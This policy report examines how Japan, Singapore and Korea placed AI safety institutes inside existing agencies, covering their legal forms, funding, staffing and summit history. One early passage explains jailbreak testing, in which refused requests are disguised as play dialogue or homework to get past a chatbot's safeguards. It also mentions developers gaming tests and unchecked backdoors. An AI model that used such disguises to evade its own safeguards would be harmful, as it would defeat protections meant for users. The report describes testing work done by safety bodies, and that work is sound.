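# AI Safety Institutes Inside Existing Agencies in Japan, Singapore and Korea

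## AI safety institutes and the summits of 2023 and 2024

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, usually without power to regulate it. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023. Japan, Singapore and South Korea each set one up in 2024 inside an existing host organisation. Japan chose IPA, a government-funded IT agency. Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Korea chose the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded research body.

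The idea of AI safety institutes grew out of an argument about who should check AI models. In 2023 the companies that built the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023), then Britain's prime minister, objected that nobody should rely on these companies to judge their own work, because they were competing to build the best models quickest. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he also refused to rush into regulation, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology not yet fully understood. A state body that tests models and leaves lawmaking to others meets both concerns, and Sunak went on to announce more or less such a body.

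### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and identified what they had in common. All three were government bodies with technical expertise at their core and no power to regulate. Each had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI in particular, and left the use of AI in specific sectors to the agencies already in charge of them.

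Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes benefited from having no power over rules or budgets, because a small expert body without such powers can skip much of the procedure that comes with them and avoid some political fights. They also thought it helped the institutes to be part of the state. A company that refuses a voluntary request from a government body has reason to fear a compulsory one later, so an institute can probably negotiate access to unreleased models more easily than a private tester.

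The three researchers sorted the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation. The research was mostly practical and experimental. The British institute, for instance, was exploring "safety cases", structured arguments that a given system is safe in a given setting. Standards included guidance on good practice for companies and agencies, such as an American draft of July 2024 on managing the misuse of powerful models, or a Japanese document that matched Japan's AI guidelines for business, point by point, with an American framework for managing AI risk. Cooperation covered the institutes' role in linking governments with one another and with companies and academics.

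The institutes did not all divide their work in the same way. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed evaluation, foundational research and information exchange as the core functions. It did not include standards, which Britain left to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science and AI. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on the evaluations of partner institutes abroad. The institutes were therefore already doing quite different amounts of laboratory work in 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that only the British one had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

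Their account describes the institutes as of October 2024. They called it simplified and warned that events might soon overtake it, and some have. For example, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023). The account is still useful for the period when the three Asian governments made their choices, because it records what an institute looked like to an informed observer at the time.

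### How an evaluation works

All this work centred on evaluation, meaning structured tests of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, in relation to a given risk.

According to Araujo and colleagues, by May 2024 the British institute had tested whether AI models could assist cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might serve harmful ends, and carry out sequences of actions by themselves in ways that people might find hard to control. It had also tested models for jailbreaks, which are ways of disguising a request to get round a model's safeguards. In such a test, testers send a chatbot requests that its developer has trained it to refuse, such as requests for help with a cyber-attack, and count the refusals. They then send the same requests in disguise, perhaps as lines in a play or as a homework exercise, and count again. If a hypothetical chatbot refused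 95 of 100 plain requests but only 40 of the disguised ones, the testers would know that a determined user could get round its safeguards, and roughly how easily.

Tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one, because testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out. The British government admitted this from the start. For this reason, it wrote that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" or bear responsibility for decisions to release one. It promised only early warning of the most worrying risks and better information for those who make these decisions.

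Araujo and colleagues cite critics who argue that developers can game the usual tests, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a bank. An institute without legal powers also depends on companies to hand over their models before release. Journalists reported in April 2024 that some companies had not given the British institute this access, but the institute denied it. In August, the American institute signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI.

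### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small expert team on the most advanced models that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Sunak promised the institute on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. On 2 November, the summit's second day, the taskforce became the institute and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

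Vice President Kamala Harris made the American announcement between these two dates, on 1 November, while visiting Britain for the summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes a plan to establish the institute "inside NIST", the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an old Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards for industry. The institute was to write guidelines, build tests for dangerous capabilities and run evaluations. It would also give regulators technical guidance, but would not be a regulator itself. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo explained that the government chose NIST to build on the agency's long history of developing standards.

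Twenty-eight countries, including China, Japan, Korea and Singapore, attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, as did the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they recognised particular risks from the most capable general-purpose models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also resolved to develop "relevant public sector capability", but did not ask anyone to found an institute.

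On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the European Union, without China, held a smaller meeting with the heads of ten AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcome, the governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public capability for testing and research. Britain offered to help other countries build theirs through its new institute. Japan, Korea and Singapore all attended, and they left with a shared intention to build testing capacity in whatever form they chose.

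Each country also had its own tie to the British project. Singapore had gone furthest. Josephine Teo, its minister for communications and information, announced the same day that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and develops the city-state's digital sector, would work with the British institute on tools for evaluating advanced models. Japan's government welcomed the institute in a short, general statement, and Korea had agreed to host the next summit.

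Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024, three and a half months after Bletchley.

Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit, which opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Leaders representing the same ten countries and the European Union that had attended the smaller Bletchley session met that day by video link. They signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which declared a shared ambition to develop an international network of institutions for the science of AI safety. The statement praised work to "create or expand" public or government-backed institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes". The wider Seoul Declaration, issued the same day and also published by the UK government, supported institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". This wording matters for the three Asian cases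 because it endorsed enlarging or redirecting a body that a government already owned.

Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre its national AI safety institute on 22 May, the summit's second day. The UK government had already counted Singapore among the countries with an institute, along with the United States and Japan, in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, dated 21 May.

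The network that governments had declared their intention to form at the Seoul summit began work six months later. The US Commerce and State Departments called its first meeting for 20 and 21 November 2024 in San Francisco, as NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) had announced beforehand. The founding members, nine countries and the European Commission, issued a mission statement there. Its opening line describes those present as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), so a body did not need "institute" in its name to take part. Korea was a founding member, although its own institute did not open until 27 November. The Korea AI Safety Institute lists an announcement of its launch as the country's AI research hub under that date.

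### Three existing hosts, and how observers read them

Within a year of the Bletchley summit, Japan, Singapore and Korea had each chosen an existing organisation to host its AI safety institute. The legal forms ranged from giving an existing body the title to founding a new unit with its own head. Observers who noticed the choice at the time drew quite different conclusions from it.

Sunak told the Seoul summit that numerous countries had "followed suit" after the British launch, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the other institutes as answers to a British call to arms. The British institute did come first, and Araujo and colleagues also judged that the British process had heavily influenced the first wave. But British ministers had an obvious interest in taking credit, and the order of the launches does not show what the governments in Tokyo or Singapore were trying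 to achieve.

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, counted Japan and Singapore with Britain and the United States as countries that had "established" institutes since November 2023. The tally is accurate, but it does not distinguish between naming an existing university centre and hiring a team of specialists to test models, which Britain had spent months doing.

*The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is more sceptical. It describes the Digital Trust Centre as having a wider scope than a pure safety institute and having to balance safety against competing interests such as innovation and the spread of AI. It also warns that the stated goals of some institutes may differ from what they visibly do. On this view, an existing body keeps its old duties when it becomes a safety institute, and the new title may change little about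 its work.

Araujo and colleagues took a position between these. They placed Japan's institute in the first wave even though they noted that it sat inside IPA. They wrote that Singapore had "repurposed an existing government body" on the first-wave model, but they had too little information to judge whether it had become a similar institution. They could not classify Korea's institute because it did not yet exist.

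The American case makes the choice of host even harder to interpret. The United States, which set up one of the first two institutes, had also put its institute inside an existing agency, citing the agency's expertise. A government could have ended up with the same arrangement because it copied the American institute faithfully, because it wanted a place at the San Francisco meeting in November, or because it lacked the money and specialists for a new body. Araujo and colleagues wrote that explaining why the institutes had emerged was beyond the scope of their brief.

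## Designating a body, hosting a secretariat and creating an institute

Governments can place an institute inside an existing host in quite different ways, some of which commit them to much more than others.

In a designation, a government gives an existing body the title and duties of the national institute without founding a new organisation. Singapore did this. The body's staff, director and offices stay the same at first, and any change has to come later, through new money, staff or tasks.

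A hosted secretariat is an office in one agency that does the work of a body in which many ministries take part. The office has staff and a workplace, though the joint body may be little more than a committee and a set of agreements. In Japan, ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations jointly established the AI Safety Institute, and its secretariat is in IPA, according to the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The report describes the whole as a "virtual organization".

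A subordinate institute, the form Korea used, is a new unit that has its own name and head but legally belongs to an older organisation. The older organisation remains legally responsible for it, even though the institute can look independent from outside, with a director who speaks at summits.

All of these differ from a free-standing body, which a government founds for the purpose and which is not part of an older organisation. Many central banks and regulators are free-standing.

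### Six tests

Names are a poor guide to form, since a government can call almost anything an institute. Six features are more reliable.

| Test | Designation | Hosted secretariat | Subordinate institute | Free-standing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | The host's | The host's | The host's | Its own |
| Head | The host's existing director | A head for the joint body or its office | Its own | Its own |
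| Budget line | Usually none at first | A share of the host's money, or payments from ministries | Often a separate line in the host's accounts | Its own |
| Staff | People already there | Host staff and people on loan | People hired for the institute, on the host's terms | Its own |
| Basis in statute | Only the host's | Only the host's | Usually only the host's | Usually its own act or charter |
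| Who can close it | The government, by withdrawing the title | The ministries that take part | The host or its ministry | Often only the legislature |

Legal personality is the capacity to sign contracts, own property and employ people in one's own name. A budget line is money that a legislature or ministry sets aside for the institute, so that the host cannot quietly spend it on something else. Whether an institute has its own staff matters in practice because people who work for an institute usually do so on its host's terms. The Japan AI Safety Institute, for example, attributed its shortage of specialists partly to restrictions on how the state may treat civil servants.

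The last row probably matters most for an institute's future. A host carries on as before if the government withdraws its designation. It also survives the closure of a subordinate institute, but people lose their jobs, and someone has to make and defend that decision.

### The American institute

On most of the tests, the American institute is clearly a subordinate institute. It has no legal existence apart from NIST and the Commerce Department. It recruited its own specialists, though Araujo and colleagues counted only about a dozen by late 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million: $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

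It also has no statute of its own. The executive branch set it up, and Congress had never formally authorised it as of June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In 2024 a Senate committee passed a version of a bill to authorise it, and four senators reintroduced the bill in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill with a similar aim, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

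Without a statute, an administration can remake the institute at will. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, first in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In January 2026, MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the House bill, called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to start its own agency.

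The test of whether the centre has its own head gives a less clear result. The post exists, but in April 2026 the White House removed its new holder, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, Transformer reported. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that appeared as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department but reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The tests therefore establish where an institute belongs in law but are much weaker evidence of who directs it from day to day, so judging its independence requires other evidence.

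### The British institute

Britain's institute is not free-standing either, although it is known as the original new body. Araujo and colleagues place it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no agency in between. The Japan AI Safety Institute saw this as a way to unite policy and technology decisions in one ministry. The British institute has no legal personality separate from the department. Ministers created it by converting a taskforce and could presumably close it.

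By the other tests, the British institute is much newer than its American counterpart. The government hired dozens of researchers for it, some of them well known in the field. By July 2026 it had almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, which also judged it the more influential of the two. Neither has the power to regulate, and neither is an organisation in its own right, so legal form cannot explain the difference in influence. Money and connections are more likely explanations. For example, the British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

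Whether Britain used an existing body depends on which date is taken as the starting point. It already had the taskforce in October 2023, but had no such body in March 2023. It is hard to see converting such a new team as reuse in the sense that applies to NIST, let alone ETRI.

The distinction between existing and new institutes is thus sharp only if "new" means having a separate legal personality, and by that test none of the five governments created a new one. The institutes differ by degree in money, staff and leadership. Britain added a great deal to what it already had, while Singapore had added only a title on the day of its announcement. It is more useful to ask how much of an institute had not existed a year earlier.

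### Layering and conversion

Political scientists have a vocabulary for changes of this sort. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four kinds of change, two of which concern the use of something that already exists. Layering is the introduction of new rules on top of old ones or alongside them. One of their examples is a voucher option that a government adds to a school system and otherwise leaves the system alone. In conversion the rules stay formally the same, but people put them to a new use. (The other two are displacement, in which new rules replace old ones, and drift, in which old rules have new effects because the world around them has changed.)

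They define all of these for rules, so applying them to agencies stretches the definitions somewhat. But they do this themselves when they cite the YMCA's move, over many years, from a mainly religious mission to broader community work as a case of conversion.

In these terms, a subordinate institute is a clear case of layering. The American government, for example, added a new unit to NIST and left NIST's other work in place. A hosted secretariat is also layering, but the new unit answers to several ministries as well as to its host.

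Designation only partly fits the concept of conversion, the turning of an old body to a new purpose. In a conversion, an institution's formal description stays the same while its practice changes. Designation changes the formal description at once, and practice may or may not follow. The host has been converted if it drops some of its earlier projects and builds up a testing programme, but not if it continues them all under a second name. Observers cannot tell from the announcement alone whether conversion has taken place.

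Layers leave the old core intact, but Mahoney and Thelen argue that small additions can accumulate until they alter the logic of the whole. Streeck and Thelen, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2005 book on the economies of rich democracies, complained that other scholars tended to understate change or to record all of it as minor adjustment. The host can also change the new unit. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in January 2026 that the American centre should concentrate on what NIST was "really good at", by which he meant standards, MeriTalk reported. An institute that began by testing dangerous capabilities could in this way come to resemble its host.

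Béland and Powell, writing on social policy, caution, however, that terms such as conversion and layering often describe a change without explaining it. Mahoney and Thelen do offer an explanation, but it has little to do with what a government wanted from the result. They expect layering where opponents can block changes to the old rules and the rules leave little room for interpretation, and conversion where opponents are weak and the rules are loose. Applied to safety institutes, this would mean that governments tend to redirect a host that has a broad mandate and no powerful defenders, and to add an office to one that has a tight mandate and several ministries watching over it. Two governments with identical motives could therefore end up with different institutional forms because their hosts differed.

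### From form to motive

How a government sets up its safety institute may not reveal its motives. Readers of the Asian cases may still infer that a government wants only the title if it gives one to an existing university centre, and that it wants the institute itself if it founds one.

1. The government chose the form of its institute.
2. Other forms were open to it.
3. Copying others, joining the international network and saving money would each have led to a different form.
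4. So the form reveals the motive.

The premise that the government chose the form is mostly true, but a government includes several actors. Mahoney and Thelen point out that an institution need not reflect the goals of any one group, and may be the unintended result of a conflict or an ambiguous compromise between people who agree on the means but not the ends. For example, a foreign ministry that wants representation abroad and a finance ministry that wants no new payroll can both agree to a secretariat in an existing agency. Japan, with ten ministries involved, is an obvious candidate for this explanation.

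Some other forms were available. Britain assembled a well-paid team inside a ministry within months, and another rich country could probably have done the same. A free-standing body would have been harder to create quickly because it usually needs legislation. Japan opened its institute three and a half months after the Bletchley summit, whereas members of the US Congress who wanted only a statutory footing for an existing institute had still not obtained it two years after their first attempt. A parliament with a secure majority might move faster. Still, a government had fewer realistic options in early 2024 than the list of possible forms suggests, so its choice reveals less about its preferences.

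The argument wrongly assumes that each motive leads to its own form. A government that copies the American institute will put a unit inside an existing agency, but one that copies only the name and the general idea can give the title to a body it already has. A government that wants to join the network needs something that foreign counterparts will recognise, though not necessarily a body called an institute, and designation is the quickest way to provide it. A government that wants to save money and scarce specialists will also use what it has. Because all of these motives can lead to a quick, cheap designation, the designation is weak evidence of which motive a government had.

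A small calculation shows how little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer begins by thinking the three motives equally likely. Suppose also that a copying government would use an existing host 80 per cent of the time, a joining government 90 per cent and a saving government 95 per cent. On learning that a government did use an existing host, the observer should put the probability of saving at

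0.95 / (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 0.36.

The probability was 0.33 beforehand, so the evidence has barely changed it. If the figures had been 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the same discovery would have raised it to 0.90 / 1.20, or 0.75. The inference works only if the motives predict different things, and these three mostly predict the same things. The calculation also favours the argument by treating the motives as mutually exclusive, when a government can easily have all three at once.

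Part of the argument still holds if we look at what a government did beyond the minimum. Joining a network takes only a name and a delegate, and saving money takes nothing new. A government that also appoints a separate head and hires people for the institute has done more than either motive required, which is some evidence that it wanted more. It might have wanted a closer likeness to the British institute, or it might simply have wanted to test AI models, which is the reason governments give for having such institutes and which the three-way list leaves out.

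### Evidence that could separate the motives

If form is weak evidence, four other kinds of observation might do better.

Timing is the easiest to check. A government that wants a seat needs something to show by the time seats are handed out, so a launch just before a summit or a first meeting fits that motive well. But ministers like to make announcements at summits whatever their reasons, and Araujo and colleagues observed that both of the first two summits were occasions for news about institutes. Timing is more useful for ruling out motives. Japan opened its institute three months before leaders at Seoul declared their ambition to form a network, so a place in that network can hardly have been the whole reason.

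Governments give many reasons for their choices, but these need discounting because few ministers will admit that they copied a neighbour. Documents written before a decision are better evidence than speeches made after it. In February 2025, a year after its founding, the Japan AI Safety Institute compared how the United States, Britain, the European Commission and Japan each combine policy with technical work. The comparison shows only that Japanese officials understood the alternatives by then. An options paper from late 2023 would be much stronger evidence, and it would count against emulation, which means adopting a policy because respected states have it, without first judging whether it works.

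One can also look at whether a government copied the name, list of functions, testing methods or internal structure. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, because two governments with the same problem may reach the same solution independently. Stronger evidence would be a feature that made sense in London or Washington but served no purpose in the country that adopted it. Scholars who compare manuscripts similarly look for shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd error by chance.

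Later spending is probably the most informative of the four because a government has to give something up to do it, but it also needs careful interpretation. A low budget does not prove that a government lacked money. Congress appropriated about $10 million for the American centre both at its start and in 2026, though the country could obviously afford more. Later conduct also does not always reflect the founders' intentions. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, traces Germany's system of vocational training to an 1897 law by which an authoritarian government hoped to weaken the unions. A century later the system was central to cooperation between unions and employers. Someone who inferred the law's purpose from the system's later functions would wrongly conclude that the government had meant to help the unions.

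The cleaner comparison is between a government's spending before and after it secured its place in the network. If the budget and staff keep growing under the same government after that, neither wanting a place nor wanting to save money can fully explain its spending, because neither gives it a reason to spend more once it has joined.

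## Japan: a cross-ministry secretariat in the agency IPA

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced Japan's institute in December 2023. He told the AI Strategy Council, a panel of academics, lawyers and company heads that advises the government, that Japan needed an organisation to research ways of evaluating AI safety and to create standards. He planned to open it in January 2024. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* lists the functions planned at that point as helping to develop software for assessing AI risks, accrediting AI companies, and coordinating with Britain and the United States.

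The institute opened a few weeks late, on 14 February, with a shorter list of duties. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set them out provisionally in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024): research on criteria and standards for safety evaluation, study of evaluation methods, and collaboration with similar institutes abroad. The list no longer included accreditation, which requires a body to decide which companies pass and gives those that fail a grievance. The remaining duties produced advice that companies were free to ignore.

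In 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the Japanese government, traced the institute's founding to Kishida's instruction at the December meeting. No statute created it. The government's innovation strategy for 2024 named it as the central institution for AI safety in Japan but did not make it a separate legal entity.

### IPA as a host

METI, the Cabinet Office and IPA announced the launch jointly but did not explain why the institute should sit in IPA. METI came closest to giving a reason when it promised to draw on the knowledge and networks it had built up through IPA and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). But that reason applies equally to AIST, a large research organisation that also had expertise in AI. One plausible explanation is that the institute's first duties were surveys, guidance and liaison, which do not require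 laboratories. This is an inference from the duties, and nobody in the government appears to have given this reason publicly.

IPA is an independent administrative agency, a Japanese legal form for bodies that do public work under a ministry's supervision but have their own legal personality. Kenji Hiramoto, one of the institute's deputy directors, said IPA has more than 600 specialists. *Data related activities in AISI and IPA* (Hiramoto, 2025) shows the institute's secretariat beside IPA's centres for digital infrastructure, digital skills and information security. IPA therefore already had experience advising companies on computer security when the institute was set up, and the institute's early guides offer much the same kind of advice.

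METI has long supervised IPA. The Digital Agency, which leads the digital reform of Japan's government, now shares this role, and the institute's organisation charts show both as supervisors as of April 2025. METI still seems to be the more important supervisor for the institute. The institute's money comes through METI, and in a project plan of January 2026 METI still labelled IPA as its own agency, without mentioning the Digital Agency.

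In June 2026 IPA changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency, but kept its Japanese name and its initials. It said that promoting information technology no longer described its work, which had grown to include AI, data, cybersecurity, training, the design of rules and support for strategic technologies, and it cited legal changes that had given it new responsibilities. The institute is thus one of several new tasks that share the agency's attention.

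The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan, which she joined in 2021 after working for IBM in Tokyo from 1999. In 2025 she also became group chief data officer at its parent company, Sompo Holdings. The government lists her under IPA when she attends meetings as director, as in the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

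This gives the institute a director who knows how a large company uses AI. It also fits poorly with the Cabinet Office's description of the institute as a public third party that checks AI from a neutral position, because Sompo itself uses AI. The conflict has been mostly theoretical because the institute has published general guidance and has not judged anyone's products. It would become more serious if the institute began to investigate companies, as the government proposed in November 2026.

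### The chain of command

The institute, which calls itself "AISI Japan" for short, works on three levels. The official charts in its slides *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (July 2026) show instructions going down and reports coming back up.

The top body is a liaison council of the ministries and agencies involved, which the institute calls the Council of AISI in English. The Cabinet Office convenes it and provides its staff. Officials at bureau-chief level use it to work out the government's AI safety policy, which then goes to the institute.

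The steering committee, one level down, turns this policy into a programme. Murakami chairs it, and its members are section heads from the ministries and representatives of the partner research bodies. It considers important questions about the institute's projects and can set up subcommittees on particular themes.

The secretariat in IPA does the daily work of surveys, drafting, technical checks and meetings with foreign counterparts. It reports its plans and results to the council. Many of its staff are on loan from ministries and private companies, according to AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025), so some will later return to the ministry whose policy they carried out at the institute.

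Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technical bodies now take part, up from nine and four in METI's original list. The research institute RIKEN joined the second group later in 2024, and the ministries for health, agriculture and transport had joined the first by April 2025. Their entry follows the spread of AI into hospitals, farms and vehicles. A 2024 count of ten ministries included two offices of the Cabinet Secretariat as separate members, but they are now counted as one.

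IPA, AIST, RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology signed a partnership agreement with the institute in August 2024. They agreed to carry out joint research with the institute, advise it and tell it about their own AI safety projects, which the institute presents together under one heading. IPA is therefore both the host of the institute's secretariat and one of its partners.

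Hiramoto also used the label "virtual organization" in his slides, and it suits the institute's leadership, which comes from several organizations. He was already running IPA's digital infrastructure centre when he joined the institute, and he kept that post. By July 2026 the secretary-general was Suguru Nishimura, a career official from the communications ministry, and the director was an insurance executive. Nishimura's office was inside an agency of the economy ministry, under policy that the Cabinet Office coordinates.

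One advantage of this structure is that the police, the defence ministry and the health ministry, which all have a legitimate interest in AI safety, did not have to surrender any powers when the institute opened. AISI Japan's annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (March 2026), adds that being part of the government allows the institute to promote national policy directly. But regular meetings have not solved every coordination problem. In a Cabinet Office consultation in March 2026, officials and partner bodies said they had nowhere to discuss Japan's position in international cooperation, and the partners wanted a regular forum for frank discussion. By then the institute had had a council, a steering committee and a partnership agreement for well over a year.

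### The path of one project's money

METI's plan for strengthening the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (January 2026), shows how the institute gets its money. The money starts in the Cabinet Office's part of a supplementary budget, which is extra spending that Japan's parliament approves during the year, and takes the following route.

1. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI.
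2. METI passes it to IPA as part of the operating grant by which the state funds the agency.
3. IPA, through the institute's secretariat, commissions private companies to do the work.

The Cabinet Office scheduled the first step for 30 January 2026, according to its *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a paper on its response to proposals from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party.

The first part of the project covers AI agents, which carry out sequences of tasks with little supervision. Contractors survey the security problems that arise when several agents work together, and the institute then produces a guide and a tool for testing them. The second part covers benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems. It is meant to produce three data sets and a program for running the tests, and to lead to a scheme for certifying AI systems. The work runs until March 2027.

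Certification would bring the institute closer to the accreditation role the government considered in 2023. But in the plan, the institute only helps design the scheme, and METI does not say who would issue the certificates.

The institute has to satisfy the Cabinet Office, METI and IPA before a contractor starts work, and none of its funding is in its own name. When the government wanted the institute to offer specialists higher and more flexible salaries, METI and IPA had to change IPA's pay rules. Supplementary budgets also have to be won each time. The ruling party's AI subcommittee therefore asked in December 2025 for steady operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI, and for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute's work. The Cabinet Office agreed that it should look into both, but noted that joint supervision needs a change in the law. In July 2026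 the institute's charts still showed only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors.

### Guides, a test tool and a memorandum

The institute's best-known products are two guides published in September 2024 and revised in March 2025. The first, on evaluation, is for businesses that build AI systems or offer them to others. It lists ten things an evaluator should consider, including harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, privacy, security, and the quality of the data a system relies on. For these it gives examples of risks and points to check, and it also covers who should evaluate a system and at what stage. The revision added material on systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

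The second guide covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for weaknesses. It explains how to put together a team, plan the attacks, choose the methods and act on the results. The institute tested the procedure on a prototype AI system before revising the guide, then added detailed steps and sample reports so that a company could repeat the exercise.

Companies still had a lot to do before they could use the guides, because an engineer cannot tell from a heading such as "control of toxic output" which questions to put to a chatbot or which answers count as a failure. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free, open-source test tool with sets of questions based on the guides. Companies can run the tool as it is or adapt the code and questions to their own products. About ten companies joined a task force in October to report on what the tool lacked. AISI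 Japan also hoped the tool would help Japan explain its approach to foreign institutes, since a working program makes a position more concrete than a guide does.

The Cabinet Office was more critical in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan published on 7 April 2026, a week after the annual report. It wrote that the institute could not build evaluation tools or evaluate AI by itself. It cited a tool for automatically checking whether AI systems give harmful output, which the institute had commissioned from NEC and other companies and published under its own name. The National Institute of Informatics had likewise made data sets on the safety of Japanese-language models, which the safety institute then supplied to other countries as its own. The Cabinet Office also complained that the safety institute used the national research bodies' results without directing their work, and that it did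 not examine AI systems for hidden backdoors or deliberate manipulation of opinion.

The criticism is harsh, but the Cabinet Office was arguing for a stronger institute and so had a reason to stress the existing one's weaknesses. Commissioning a tool is also normal for a small public body. The institute had never planned to do its own research and development, as Hiramoto (2024) repeated in *AI safety initiative in Japan*, so it had done roughly what it set out to do. By 2026 the government wanted a different kind of institute.

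The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American AI company Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The two sides agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating AI models, to develop tools and benchmarks for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and to exchange views on where the technology is heading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi the same day, with Murakami present.

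The Cabinet Office's summary of the main points does not include testing Anthropic's models before their release. The April 2026 plan describes evaluating new products from companies that have signed such memoranda as future work for the institute. The agreement therefore gave the institute a relationship with a leading developer and probably a better chance of access later, but it is weak evidence that the institute was already testing the most advanced models.

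The institute has also published guides on data quality, responding to AI incidents and the work of a company's chief AI officer. With METI, it runs the expert group on Japan's AI guidelines for business. It also contributes to international standards and organises trials with more than 30 companies and other bodies in fields such as healthcare and robotics. Nearly all of this helps businesses to adopt AI with fewer accidents. That fits the purpose the Cabinet Office set in April 2026, under which the institute should hold the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI and so make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use it. This purpose gives the institute a reason to find problems but also a reason not to slow down the companies it advises.

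### Problems the institute sees in its own position

The institute is unusually frank about its difficulties. A short section near the end of its annual report describes problems that come from its "special circumstances". Several of these problems concern its legal form.

One difficulty is that so many organisations take part. Each has its own computer systems and rules on handling information, and the institute has to work with all of them because it is a virtual organisation. AISI Japan describes the resulting governance as layered and admits that this makes quick and flexible responses difficult. This is a serious weakness because, by its own account, AI companies replace their products within months and foreign bodies publish new reports every month.

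The scope of the work is another difficulty. The institute set itself up as a team of technical specialists, but the people who use its guides would prefer advice that covers both safety and how to use AI. They also want help with data quality, which involves personal information and copyright as well as engineering. The institute concluded that it would have to work with others on questions that technology alone cannot settle. Adding partners is likely to add to the layers it already complains about.

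The third problem is the shortage of specialists, which the institute still blamed partly on the terms of state employment.

The section closes by citing a November 2024 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that lists ten possible risks from future AI. One is that institutions might fail to keep up with the technology. The institute strongly implies that it is an example, but does not say so outright.

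A free-standing institute would also have faced the shortage of specialists and had to consult the ministries. The different rules on information result more directly from the use of a hosted secretariat, because a single organisation with its own staff could have adopted one set of rules. In 2026 the government responded by enlarging the institute and giving it new tasks while leaving it in IPA.

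### A new mandate in 2026

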